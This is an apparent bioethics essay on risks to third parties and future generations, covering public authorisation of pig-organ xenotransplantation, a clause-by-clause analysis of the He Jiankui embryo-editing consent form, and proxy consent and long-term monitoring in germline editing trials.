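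Xenotransplantation could also pass this test, since almost anyone might one day need a kidney. But it would fail for a woman in a country with no transplant centre who shared the risk of an epidemic and could never receive an organ. Widening access to pig organs would therefore help justify the risk to her, as would paying for her country's disease surveillance.

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them together. For risks, the result depends on when we compare them. If we do so before the transplants, a patient who may die without a kidney has a far stronger claim than a stranger who faces a one in 800,000 chance of death, so the transplants should go ahead. But comparing people one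 at a time leaves out the total, which in that example is one expected death among the public for every recipient.

If we judged pig-organ transplants only by their outcome, they would look unjustifiable after an epidemic, because each person who died would have lost as much as any patient could have gained. The same standard would rule out driving, because some pedestrian eventually dies. Scanlon replies that people can demand reasonable precautions without demanding that everyone avoid all risk. For pig organs, those precautions would include the screening and sample storage described earlier.

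Hansson's test seems the most useful of the three because it depends on things governments and sponsors can decide, such as who receives organs, who pays for surveillance and who gets help in an outbreak. None of the theories establishes who should make these decisions.

### Ethics review for bystanders

Research ethicists usually call third parties bystanders. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman has argued for about two decades that research rules should protect them. According to Hurst and colleagues, he first asked for ethics policies to state that investigators and committees should consider harms to people outside the study. He later argued that institutional review boards should have an explicit duty to protect bystanders. David Resnik and Richard Sharp made a similar case in *Protecting Third Parties in Human Subjects Research* (2006).

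Daniel Wikler disagrees about the method and would look for less burdensome alternatives before expanding the boards' task beyond looking after research subjects. He has a practical point, because board members who can read a consent form closely may have no idea how to estimate the chance of an epidemic. A board in Chicago also has no obvious authority to accept that chance on behalf of people in Mexico City. But Kimmelman's first proposal would require very little of boards. A board that had to consider a recipient's husband could at least ask whether anyone had told him about the risk.

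In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), Seema Shah and colleagues proposed a separate body to review challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. In 2017 an ethics panel chaired by Shah had advised that a Zika challenge trial would be premature, partly because volunteers might pass the virus to sexual partners or a foetus. Shah and colleagues thought that getting bystanders' consent might be impossible in some cases and problematic in others. They wanted funding agencies to keep lists of qualified reviewers who could form this body and examine a whole programme of research before it began.

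Hurst and colleagues see a conflict of interest if the funder is a company that owns the patents on the pigs. They would put such a committee in an academic medical centre or a government agency. Their precedent is the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, through which NIH reviewed novel genetic research in public and issued non-binding recommendations. An expert committee could judge whether a trial had reduced the risk as far as was reasonable, but the public would not have chosen it to accept the remaining risk.

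### Asking the public

Public authorisation is permission that a legitimate public body gives for a risk, on behalf of people who could not be asked individually. *Clinical Islet Xenotransplantation* (Matsumoto and Matsumoto, 2024) includes it in a list of ethical requirements drawn from the International Xenotransplantation Association, because the infection risk extends beyond the patient.

Long before the current trials, *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (Bach, Fishman and colleagues, 1998) called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation. The journalist Lisa Seachrist reported at the time that the argument rested on a contrast with vaccination. A vaccination programme protects the population but occasionally causes a bad reaction in an individual, while a xenotransplant may help an individual but puts the population at risk. Bach and colleagues therefore wanted the public to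 deliberate on whether xenotransplantation was in society's interest, and a national body to regulate it if the moratorium ended.

Other researchers accepted much of the argument but rejected the moratorium. Daniel Salomon of the Scripps Research Institute told Seachrist that he agreed with everything in the paper except the conclusion. Sachs, Colvin and colleagues (1998) also opposed a moratorium in *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium*. Opponents had a fair point, since a society can hold a debate without stopping every trial. But if the debate is about whether to expose the public at all, starting trials before it is settled partly decides the question.

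In 2000, before any trial began, the Canadian government funded an arm's-length public consultation, which the Canadian Public Health Association's *Animal-to-human transplantation* (2001) describes. The organisers ran a telephone survey of 1,500 people and surveys by post and on a website. They also held six citizen forums, each with 15 to 23 people who met for two and a half days. Forum participants read background material, questioned experts in transplantation, infectious disease, law, ethics and animal welfare, and heard from a transplant recipient.

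Among the most informed respondents, 34 per cent opposed xenotransplantation under any conditions, 19 per cent thought it was too soon, and 46 per cent supported it only if researchers and regulators resolved several concerns before clinical trials. The advisory group concluded that most informed Canadians opposed proceeding at that time, and recommended that Canada wait. Its co-chair Heather Ross, who directed a heart transplant programme in Toronto, told CMAJ that the majority believed too little was known about the risks of crossing the species barrier.

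The same figures can be read as more favourable to xenotransplantation. Together, the "too soon" and "yes, with conditions" groups made up 65 per cent of respondents, none of whom ruled the technology out. The forum panelists, who may have been the most informed respondents, numbered at most 138. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so although 53 per cent opposed proceeding, a majority of Canadians might not have done so if equally informed. A xenotransplantation researcher who had supported holding the consultation argued that the advisory group had misread its own data.

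Ivinson and Bach replied in 2002 that both sides were wrong to treat the consultation as a vote. Bach, who had called for public deliberation four years earlier, was by then a paid consultant to Novartis, which had an interest in selling xenotransplants. Their point is still a good one. A few dozen people can show which reasons and conditions matter to the public after careful thought, but nobody elected them, so a minister or legislature has to make the decision and answer for it.

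The panelists attached conditions that were at least as informative as the percentages. They wanted strict and transparent laws before any trial, and more work on alternatives such as prevention, mechanical devices and human organ donation. The advisory group recommended both. On Nozick's view, developing alternatives is part of what a cautious public owes the patients it keeps waiting. In 2010 Health Canada said it had not yet approved any xenotransplantation trial.

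When American institutions have invited public comment, few people have responded. The FDA asked for comments on renewing the information requirements in the infectious disease guideline in October 2021 and received one letter. Northwestern posted public notice of its biosafety committee's meeting and received no comments. The committee approved the trial 6–0 in a 29-minute video meeting. Two of the six voting members were local people with no ties to the university.

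The members did some useful work in that time, such as noticing that the trial documents listed tests for 18 pig pathogens while the sponsor's website referred to more than 40. But a lack of comments doesn't show that the people of Chicago accept the risk. Most presumably never saw the notice, and those who did would have needed far more than that to form a view. The Canadian panelists, by comparison, had more than two days and the help of many experts.

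Even after a well-run consultation, a vote in parliament would not mean that the public had consented as a patient does. The 34 per cent of informed Canadians who opposed xenotransplantation under any conditions would bear the same risk as everyone else and could not withdraw from it. A later government could stop new transplants but could not undo the exposure from earlier ones. Parliament's authorisation can still make the risk legitimate if the people who bear it had a fair chance to influence the decision and the terms treat them fairly. This standard is lower than consent, but it is the only one available for a risk to a whole population.

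### Patients who cross borders

An epidemic could spread beyond the country that authorised the transplant. WHO's *The 2018 Changsha Communiqué* (2018) is an attempt to address this risk. It presents the conclusions of a meeting that WHO convened in China, which do not necessarily represent WHO policy. The participants agreed that no xenotransplantation should take place without effective government regulation. Because of the risk to the community, they also wanted trials to offer a high expectation of benefit. They wrote that a regulatory system "must" include scientific and ethical assessment and "should" involve the public, so public involvement seems to be the weaker requirement.

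The communiqué recommends that states ban xenotransplantation if they lack the capacity to regulate it. This is sensible for infection control, but it can leave a country sharing the risk while its patients have no access to the organs. The participants partly anticipated this by asking WHO to promote equitable access to successful products, though Hansson's test would require more than promotion.

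A ban in one country can also send patients to another. Matsumoto and Matsumoto use the term xenotourism for travel to countries with looser regulation. Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues (2025), in *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper on the History, Current Status*, report that a registry recorded 29 study protocols between 1995 and 2010, covering procedures in 12 countries, nine of which lacked national rules in line with WHO's guidance. The registry relied partly on monthly internet searches, so it may well have missed clinics that did not advertise or publish.

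Hawthorne and colleagues also describe a programme in Moscow that apparently gave rabbit islets, the cell clusters that make insulin, to hundreds of people with diabetes, with no known report of the outcome. In Mexico, which then had no rules on xenotransplantation, doctors gave pig islets to adolescents. Matsumoto and Matsumoto count 23 teenagers in two trials there from 2000 to 2003 and report improvements in their diabetes. Those improvements matter to the patients, but other people still had no say in the infection risk.

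A traveller who comes home after a transplant abroad has no study team nearby, and her family doctor may not know about the operation. Her government did not authorise the transplant but is now responsible for protecting the people around her. The communiqué calls on states to make sure public health officials know about such patients and have plans for any infection they bring back. Punishing her would give the next traveller a reason to hide the operation. A clinic that offered her testing and immunosuppressants without the threat of prosecution would be much more likely to learn where she went, which animal the organ came from and who lives with her.

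## What the parents were told in the He Jiankui experiment

The first known births from edited embryos came from He Jiankui's experiment in Shenzhen, China. The researchers put online an English translation of their consent form, which shows what they asked the couples to accept.

### From recruitment to conviction

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology, started the project in June 2016. He recruited couples through an HIV/AIDS support network, with help from its director. In each couple, the man had HIV and the woman did not.

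Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) summarises the provincial investigators' findings. Between March 2017 and November 2018, He Jiankui used a fake ethics approval certificate to enrol eight couples. China did not allow people with HIV to use assisted reproduction, so he had other people take the blood tests in the volunteers' place. One couple quit, five did not conceive and two women became pregnant.

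The team edited CCR5, the gene for a protein on the surface of immune cells. HIV usually needs this protein to enter the cell. Some people of European descent inherit a variant called delta 32, which lacks 32 of the gene's bases and disables the protein. People with two copies of the variant are highly resistant to HIV, and He Jiankui wanted to give children the same resistance.

One of the women gave birth to twin girls in October 2018. On 25 November, He Jiankui released a video about the twins, whom he called Lulu and Nana. Three days later he presented his data at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong and disclosed a second pregnancy. A third child was born from that pregnancy.

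A Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues on 30 December 2019. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), he received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years and Qin Jinzhou a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* explains that their crime was illegal medical practice, because none of them had a doctor's licence. Prosecutors showed that the team had fabricated its ethics approval. The court also found that doctors had unknowingly transferred edited embryos to the two women, according to South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

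The trial settled little about consent. China Daily reported that the judges heard the case in private, and Lei and Qiu (2020) complained in *Chinese Bioethicists* that the court itself had published nothing. State media said He Jiankui had deceived both the volunteers and the authorities, according to a New York Times report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The most detailed evidence of what the couples were told is therefore the consent form and He Jiankui's account of his meetings with them.

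### The form, clause by clause

The consent form for women, labelled version 3.0, has eleven articles and six annexes on 23 pages. Its first sentence calls the study "an AIDS vaccine development project", but the project disabled a gene in an embryo, whereas a vaccine trains the immune system of the person who receives it.

Article 1 discloses the use of CRISPR-Cas9 to knock out the CCR5 gene in the embryo, so that the babies obtain "the genotype of the Northern European" and natural immunity to HIV. In *The Consent Form in the Chinese CRISPR Study*, Shaw (2020) objects that this information appears only in jargon most participants would not understand.

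He also objects that northern Europeans have no such immunity. This is slightly overstated, because the few with two copies of delta 32 are highly resistant, although one copy only slows the disease. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* adds that some strains of HIV use a different protein and have infected people with two copies. Even reproducing delta 32 exactly would therefore not have provided the immunity in Article 1.

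Article 2 describes the ordinary risks of IVF quite frankly, including a potentially life-threatening reaction to the hormones. It also classes the experimental process as a trade secret.

Article 3 of the form lists the main danger of the editing, which is off-target effects, or mutations at places in the genome that the team did not mean to change. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* is therefore wrong to claim that the form omits them. But the article doesn't explain how such a mutation might affect a child, and it immediately disclaims the team's responsibility for one.

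Six of the nine clauses in Article 3 contain such a denial. They cover disputes with the hospital, a failed edit, off-target mutations, HIV caught from the father, birth defects, and HIV caught from the mother. Shaw argues that researchers who attempt something so experimental should take on more responsibility.

The consent form gave couples two different forecasts of their chances. Article 5 says the project "will likely help you produce HIV-resistant infants", while Article 3 says it is "normal" if the infants have no immunity.

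The team agrees in Article 7 of the form to pay up to 280,000 yuan per couple for IVF, travel, lodging, tests during pregnancy and care around the birth. Article 8 limits compensation for a research injury to 50,000 yuan. The form names the university as the source of funding, but He Jiankui said at the summit that he had paid the medical expenses himself and that the university had not known about the study.

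The publicity clauses heavily favour the team. Article 10 lets it publish a photograph of the baby taken on the day of birth. In an annex, a guardian grants the team a ten-year licence to use the child's image on billboards, in advertising and on product packaging, and the team keeps any profit. The licence is "non-revocable", so a parent gives irrevocable consent on behalf of a newborn. He Jiankui told the summit that Chinese law forbids publicly identifying people with HIV, so much of the licence may have been unusable.

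The parents, by contrast, could not explain or announce anything about the project without permission, and would owe damages if they did. The process was also a trade secret, so a worried mother could not have described it to an outside doctor without legal risk.

### What it cost to leave

On the signature page, the volunteer declares that she can withdraw at any time "without any reason". Article 6 sets the price.

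| When the couple leaves | Terms in Article 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Before ovarian stimulation is complete | No conditions |
| After stimulation, before embryo transfer | No repayment, but the team stops paying |
| After two failed cycles, miscarriages, or abortions because of serious disease in the foetus | No repayment, and the team pays the couple 2,000 yuan |
| Between embryo transfer and 28 days after the birth, for any other reason | Repayment of everything the team has spent, plus 100,000 yuan if the couple do not pay within ten days |

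The terms are close to normal until the embryo transfer. A team may stop paying for treatment that a couple no longer want, and Shaw finds this part of the article not unreasonable.

A couple who withdrew after the transfer could owe as much as 380,000 yuan, which Shaw puts at over £40,000. That is more than seven times the limit on compensation for an injury. Milne and Middleton, in *"Informed Consent" to edit embryos*, report that an average IVF cycle in China costs 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, so the debt could equal the price of a dozen cycles. They conclude that these terms clearly contradict international standards on withdrawal without penalty.

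Research participants do not buy their care by promising to finish a study, so the repayment was not a refund, though the team might have defended it as one because it had paid for treatment in return for data. The extra 100,000 yuan was not a refund either, and the form describes it as a fine.

A woman who left the experiment during a pregnancy might refuse further tests, give birth at a hospital she chose, or end the pregnancy because she no longer wanted to carry an edited child. Article 6 waives repayment after an abortion only if doctors have found genetic defects or another serious disease. A woman who had an abortion because of second thoughts about the editing would apparently have owed the full amount.

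The team may not have applied its terms strictly. The annexes list amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the foetus and tests the cells in it, as the most accurate check for unintended edits. The transcript of He's Hong Kong talk, *Human embryo editing*, suggests that the twins' mother declined it, and nothing in it indicates that anyone fined her. But a couple who had read Article 6 could not have counted on that leniency, and many would have stayed in the study rather than risk a fine.

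People who want to hold pig-organ recipients to their promises can cite the risk of an epidemic. A couple who left this study would not have put strangers at risk, and the penalty for leaving protected the team's money and results.

### Sperm washing and the missing alternative

The couples did not need gene editing to have a child without HIV. A child does not inherit HIV through genes; the virus has to infect the mother or the embryo. In semen, the virus is mainly in the fluid around the sperm, so a laboratory can wash the fluid away and inject a single clean sperm into each egg. Rita Vassena, the scientific director of a group of fertility clinics, says in MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019) that IVF laboratories have used extended sperm washing for almost two decades, in thousands of patients.

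The twins' father had HIV, but medication had already reduced it to an undetectable level in his blood, and the team washed his sperm. The mother did not have HIV. The girls were therefore very unlikely to catch it from him, even without the edit. The edit could help only if one of them was exposed to HIV later in life, when she could protect herself in the same ways as other people.

The form never offers sperm washing as an alternative to editing. It lists the procedure in an annex, as one line in a table of laboratory steps. Article 3 says that IVF gives the "least possibility" of passing on the virus, but only to explain why the team will not be responsible if the virus is passed on anyway. A very attentive reader might have inferred from this that IVF would be enough without editing.

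In Hong Kong, someone asked He Jiankui whether he had told the parents about other ways to avoid infecting their child. He answered that the volunteers were well educated and already had a lot of information about HIV drugs and "other approaches". That may be true, since they belonged to a support network whose members shared the latest research, but he was still obliged to tell the parents about the alternatives himself. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) concludes that he did not.

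Chen and colleagues add that he hid his financial interests. He held shares in two genetic-testing companies, and the couples might have wanted to know that the man explaining the experiment could profit from the field it promoted.

### What the edits did

The team never published its manuscript in a journal, but MIT Technology Review obtained a copy and printed excerpts with comments from specialists. In the summary, the team claims to have reproduced the protective variant, delta 32. Fyodor Urnov, a genome-editing scientist at Berkeley, calls this "a deliberate falsehood", because neither girl has that variant.

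*Protecting the innocents* reports that Nana instead has one copy of the gene that lacks four bases and another with one extra base. Lulu has one copy that lacks 15 bases and one unedited copy.

A cell reads a gene three bases at a time. Removing four bases or adding one shifts the reading of everything that follows, much as delta 32 does, so Nana's two copies probably do not work. Losing 15 bases removes five of the protein's building blocks and leaves the rest in order. Lulu may therefore have one slightly altered copy and one normal one, and her cells can almost certainly still make the protein that HIV uses. According to the manuscript, she has partial resistance at best.

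Nobody knew whether even Nana's edits would protect her from HIV. According to Urnov, the team could have tested this by freezing the embryos, making the same edits in immune cells in the laboratory and exposing those cells to the virus. The couples lacked this information because the team skipped that test, not because the science was at an early stage.

The edits may also have done harm. Kiran Musunuru, a geneticist and cardiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American that people without CCR5 are more vulnerable to severe reactions to some other viruses, possibly including influenza, which is far more common than HIV. The form contains no warning of this risk.

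He Jiankui knew before the transfer that one embryo was only partly edited. By his account, he explained to the parents what this meant for HIV infection and reminded them that they could choose between the embryos or leave the trial. They asked for both embryos to be transferred. He also told them about one possible off-target mutation, far from any known gene, which later tests on the newborns did not find. If his account is accurate, these conversations were the best part of the consent process, because the parents received specific results while they could still leave without paying.

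The couple could not choose an embryo that had not been exposed to the editing tool, because the protocol called for injecting the tool into each egg together with the sperm. The partly edited embryo had gone through all the risks of editing and gained almost none of the hoped-for benefit. They may have wanted it anyway because two embryos give a better chance of pregnancy than one.

He Jiankui also could not have explained mosaicism to the parents, because he seems not to have noticed it. Mosaicism means that cells in the same body carry different edits, and it happens when the embryo divides before the editing tool has finished. In MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019), Musunuru reports that the manuscript's own data show mosaicism, with signs of it in both embryos and in Lulu's placenta. Nana may therefore have some cells with working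 CCR5 genes, which HIV could infect.

Testing an embryo cannot rule out a harmful edit, because a clinic removes only a few of its 200 to 300 cells. If a fifth of the cells carried a harmful edit and the clinic tested five at random, it would miss the edit about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). If a tenth carried it, the clinic would miss it 59 per cent of the time. Real tests are less reliable than this because the clinic doesn't sample at random. It takes cells from the outer layer, which forms the placenta rather than the child. The consent form nevertheless presents genome sequencing as a way to ensure that the team transfers only healthy embryos.

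### Two meetings with the couples

He Jiankui described two rounds of consent. In the first, a member of his laboratory talked informally with the volunteers for two hours. About a month later they came to Shenzhen, where he spent an hour and ten minutes going through the form with them himself. CGTN's *Gene-editing baby controversy* also reports that he said two observers were present and the couples had received printed copies beforehand. He said he explained 20 pages line by line, then gave the couples time to talk in private and the option of deciding later at home.

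The couples had two meetings a month apart, with the form in hand, which is more than many participants in ordinary trials get. But covering 20 pages in 70 minutes allowed only three and a half minutes a page, including questions, for material on guide RNA, whole-genome sequencing and blastocyst biopsy. Milne and Middleton used standard readability scores and found that the form would probably be clear only to people with at least a degree. They tested the English translation, so the scores are a rough guide to how readable the Chinese text was. Asked at the summit what evidence he had that the couples understood, He Jiankui replied that they were very well educated.

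He Jiankui could explain the work simply. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* quotes his video, in which he told the public that the procedure "removed the doorway through which HIV enters to infect people". The first page of the couples' consent form should have had a sentence like that, followed by an equally simple one about what could go wrong.

He Jiankui explained the consent form himself, which was also a mistake because he had conceived the project, paid for much of it and stood to become famous if it worked. When asked whether anyone on the team had training in obtaining consent, he said that he had read NIH guidelines while drafting the form.

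### Free IVF for people whom clinics turned away

These couples had few other ways to have a child because Chinese clinics could not lawfully treat them. Jeanne O'Brien, a fertility doctor who commented on the manuscript, points to the intense pressure from family and society to have children. Chen and colleagues describe discrimination by employers and insurers against people with HIV, which would make a promise of HIV-resistant children especially attractive. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* values the IVF, care and allowances at $40,000 in total.

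Shaw thinks that offering free IVF in exchange for risky research could amount to coercion, and that if HIV-positive men had no other access to IVF, the couples were effectively coerced even without the financial incentive. Strictly speaking, coercion requires a threat, and couples who turned down the offer would have been no worse off than before. Exploitation is a better description, because the team took advantage of a need that other people had created. Desperate people can still choose voluntarily, as many dialysis patients do when they join a kidney trial, but the terms of an offer should give extra protection to people in a weak position, and these terms gave the couples less.

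Once the woman was pregnant, leaving the experiment would have cost the couple more than they could probably pay. This threat in the terms amounted to coercion.

The team could also have given the couples fertility treatment without the experiment, since it was already washing the sperm and evading the ban on treating them. Without the Cas9 injection, the couples would have had the same chance of a healthy child with fewer risks. The team chose to offer the treatment only with the experiment.

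### An ethics committee on paper

A working ethics committee would have caught much of this by comparing the consent form with the team's application for ethics review, as Shaw did. The application describes a plan to edit embryos with CRISPR-Cas9, does not mention an AIDS vaccine, and compares the project to the work on IVF that won a Nobel Prize. The researchers described the experiment more plainly to the supposed reviewers than to the people taking part.

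The application is dated 7 March 2017 and refers to the signatures of all committee members, but Shaw found no signatures on the copy online. The hospital named on it denied approving the study. The public registration of the trial is dated 8 November 2018, after the twins' birth.

He Jiankui said that about four people had reviewed the consent form, including an American professor. Informal reviewers can improve the wording, but they have no power to stop a study and no duty to ask why the fertility doctors are not listed as authors or whose blood is being tested.

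### Whether a perfect form would have been enough

An excellent consent form would have called the study an attempt to edit embryos. It would have explained in plain words that sperm washing already prevents infection from the father, that the edit was untested against HIV, and that no test could show which edits the child's cells would carry. It would also have disclosed the scientist's companies and allowed the parents to speak to anyone and leave the study without charge. A trained counsellor with no stake in the project would have gone through the form with each couple.

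With such a form, the couples would have known what they were choosing, and the pregnant women could have left the trial without fear of a debt. The trial would probably also have had few or no participants, because few people who understood the form would have wanted the edit if they could have had IVF without it. If the team still refused to offer IVF without the edit, it would have had to disclose that in the form too.

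Some couples might have signed even then, because an edited child seemed better than no child. But the treatment would have worked as well without editing, so the risks of editing were avoidable. A defender of the experiment could argue that parents accept risks for their future children all the time, for instance by conceiving at 42, and that outsiders should not overrule them. A woman who conceives at 42, however, cannot have that pregnancy at a younger age. Musunuru told IRB Advisor, in *Gene altered twins face uncertain future*, that if there is basically no benefit, no amount of risk is acceptable. The parents could consent to hormone injections and egg collection for themselves, but their permission on behalf of the child, who could not be consulted, needed a benefit to justify it.

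He Jiankui relied heavily on that permission. At each difficult point in his talk, he said the volunteers had made the decision, both to transfer the partly edited embryo and to go ahead despite the off-target finding. One questioner in Hong Kong asked why he had left such a decision to the patients when scientists and doctors had a responsibility of their own. The discussion moved on before he answered. A surgeon who thinks an operation is pointless should decline to perform it, even if the patient clearly asks for it. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that participants' consent is only one element of ethical treatment, and perhaps the last, and that questions about science and human values come first.

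The couples could not have authorised the experiment on behalf of everyone else. The biologist David Baltimore reminded the audience of the first summit's position in 2015 that clinical germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had dealt with the safety issues and society had reached broad agreement. He Jiankui said that he had been encouraged by surveys in which most people supported editing to treat or prevent disease, but supporting editing in general is not the same as approving a secret trial on eight couples. The doctors who transferred the embryos without knowing they had been edited had not agreed to the experiment either, and a better consent form for the parents would not have changed that.

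Consent would count for more from the rare couples who cannot produce an embryo free of a serious inherited disease. Editing could give their child a benefit that embryo testing and sperm washing cannot, and a good consent form would help them decide whether that benefit was worth the risk. But their clinic would still test only five of an embryo's 200 cells, so even an honest doctor could tell them only that nobody knew what genetic changes the other cells carried.

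## Children and descendants bound by a choice made for them

A couple who have an embryo edited choose a genetic change that their child will live with and may pass on. Proxy consent is permission that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot decide. When parents give it for a child in a study, researchers usually call it parental permission, because it carries less authority than the consent a person gives for herself.

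### What parents may decide for a child

In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Sarah Prince, who had let her nine-year-old niece offer religious magazines for sale on the street at night. The court wrote that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. A similar limit applies in medicine, where a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion and die, but if she refuses one for her young son, a court will usually order it.

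American research rules are stricter still. If a study poses substantially more than minimal risk to a child, an ethics committee can generally approve it only if the child might benefit directly. The benefit must also justify the risk, and the balance between the two must be at least as good as the available alternatives offer. He Jiankui's experiment would have failed the last test, because sperm washing was a safer alternative.

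The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed limiting parents' choices for the sake of the adult their child will become. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he described rights that adults must protect until the child is old enough to use them. A two-month-old can't walk, but cutting off her legs would already violate her right to walk down the street later. Parents should likewise avoid closing off important choices before the child can make them.

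Kelly Ormond, a geneticist and bioethicist at Stanford, says in Popular Science's *The gene-edited Chinese twins represent a multi-generational ethical quandary* that geneticists already try to defer anything without immediate medical importance. They generally don't test children for conditions that begin in adulthood, such as Huntington's disease, because the children can decide as adults whether they want to know.

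Protection against HIV could have waited too. At 18 the twins could have chosen condoms or preventive drugs, and researchers have edited the CCR5 gene in the immune cells of consenting adults. Tay-Sachs disease, by contrast, usually kills children before they are old enough to decide, so a safe edit that prevented it would give them more choices.

A reasonable reading of Feinberg's argument is that parents need a strong reason, based on the child's own interests, to make an important and permanent choice that she could have made herself. The argument can't require parents to keep every option open, since any upbringing closes some. For example, a child who spends her afternoons on the violin has less time to become a gymnast.

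### Subject, patient or third party

An edited embryo's role in a trial is unclear. US regulations define a research subject as a living individual, and they treat an embryo as a foetus only once it has implanted in the womb, so an embryo in a dish is neither a subject nor a foetus. A child born from it becomes a subject when the team collects data about her, but by then the edit was made years ago. The regulations on research with children fit the follow-up better than the experiment itself.

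An ethics committee could close this gap by treating the future child as a subject from the start. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* suggests that a committee might refuse a trial because an unborn child cannot consent, but that the parents' consent might be enough if editing were as safe as existing fertility treatments, such as injecting a single sperm into an egg.

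If the future child is a patient instead, the doctor has to act for her benefit and may not expose her to risk just to produce knowledge. Correcting a fatal mutation might qualify as treatment. However, *Human germline editing in the era of CRISPR-Cas* points out that the edit cannot be therapy for her descendants, because they are different people from the embryo the doctor edited. The paper therefore prefers edits that the child would not pass on.

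If the child is a third party, she is, much like the wife of a pig-organ recipient, exposed to a risk that other people accepted, and her mother's consent does not cover it.

All three answers set roughly the same requirement for the child: she must stand to gain enough to justify the risk, and there must be no safer way to achieve the same thing. The label matters more for her own children. Nobody enrols or treats them, so they are third parties whichever label applied to their mother.

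### Whether the experiment wronged a child who owes her existence to it

Suppose a couple join an editing trial in March, and the clinic fertilises an egg it collects that month. If they had stayed out, they would have conceived in June with a different egg and sperm. The editing gives their daughter, Anna, a mutation that causes heart disease at 40. She has a good life and is glad to be alive.

Anna cannot say that the trial made her worse off, because without it her parents would have had a different child. Yet most people would think exposing her to the mutation was wrong. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem and discussed it at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

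Parfit thought that one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody. If the couple could have had a healthier child in June, that counts against the trial. But this gives Anna no complaint of her own. James Woodward argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. If an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race and the plane then crashes, it has saved his life but still wronged him.

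In the He case, if the embryologist had left out the editing tool and transferred the same embryos, the same twins would have been born without the edits. The fertility treatment may have determined who existed, but the separate decision to edit only changed what happened to them. The non-identity problem therefore does not excuse the edit.

Embryo selection differs from editing because it cures nobody. If a clinic has one embryo with a disease and one without, and transfers the healthy one, the first is never born and the second would never have had the disease. If the clinic instead edits the first embryo and transfers it, the edit can benefit or harm the person who grows from it. Supporters of editing can fairly say that this makes editing more like medicine than embryo selection is.

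The distinction is less clear in practice. Robert Sparrow argues in *Human Germline Genome Editing* (2022) that doctors would probably edit several embryos, test them and transfer the best. Editing would then help determine who was born.

Nicole and Asaf Ezra, a couple interviewed for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), show another way this could happen. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes growths in the digestive system that can become cancerous. Surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. They have gone through rounds of IVF to find embryos without the mutation. They found one, but the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage.

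The Ezras do not want to pass on the mutation, so they would probably use an affected embryo only if someone could edit it first. A person who grew from that embryo could hardly complain that a doctor had edited her, because otherwise she would not exist.

She could still complain that the doctor acted too soon. Embryos keep for many years in liquid nitrogen. If a clinic used a poor editing tool in 2027 when a much safer one seemed likely by 2037, it could have kept the same embryo frozen, and the same person could have been born later without the damage. But waiting would make pregnancy considerably riskier for the mother, Nicole, who is 38 and would be 48 by then.

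Most American courts reject "wrongful life" claims, in which a disabled child sues over having been born, partly because judges cannot compare her life with never existing. A few states let the child recover extra medical costs. A claim about careless germline editing might do better, because it could compare two possible lives of the same person. A sponsor could spare the child that argument by promising in advance to pay for any extra care she needed, without requiring her to prove fault.

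### Following children and grandchildren

American doctors once gave pregnant women a synthetic oestrogen called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported a rare vaginal cancer in eight young women, and the mothers of seven of them had taken the drug. Researchers have since followed volunteers who are the daughters, sons and, in some cases, granddaughters of women who took DES. Harm from a germline edit could take as long to appear.

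The philosopher Bryan Cwik argued in *Designing Ethical Trials of Germline Gene Editing* (2017) that research ethics is poorly prepared for this. *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada* quotes his warning that monitoring would expose later generations to "potential abuse, exploitation, and psychological harms". It also raises doubts about their privacy and about whether they would be taking part voluntarily.

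In the DES studies, doctors had already exposed people to the drug when researchers asked for their help. A germline trial would itself create the exposure and rely on people who did not yet exist to supply the safety data. Those people would owe the investigators nothing. Even a granddaughter who thought the data valuable could reasonably say she was not responsible for the trial's design.

Many families would probably drop out of monitoring. *Initial heritable genome editing* describes earlier experience with assisted reproduction, including mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors use a donor's egg to avoid passing on disease from the mother's mitochondria. Some parents refused to let researchers monitor their child, others withdrew consent, and others moved away and lost touch. The paper predicts that interest will fade fairly quickly when the children seem healthy.

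Even a well-run study would have little information by the third generation. Suppose a trial produces 100 children, and 60 of them stay in the study as adults. If they have 1.5 children each on average, the original couples will have 90 grandchildren through them. If each edited adult carries an unintended mutation on one of two gene copies, about 45 of those grandchildren will inherit it. If the parents of 70 per cent of these carriers agree to monitoring, the team will have data on about 31.

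Even if all 31 grandchildren were healthy, the mutation could still plausibly be causing serious disease in about 9 per cent of those who inherit it. The result would also come several decades after the trial began. A germline trial therefore needs strong evidence of safety before the first pregnancy, because monitoring the grandchildren cannot replace it.

Someone also has to decide how long the monitoring lasts and who carries it out. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* describes South African guidelines that required researchers to commit to lifelong monitoring of anyone born after an edit. This puts the duty on the right people, because researchers can be obliged to offer free check-ups for life without the child being obliged to attend.

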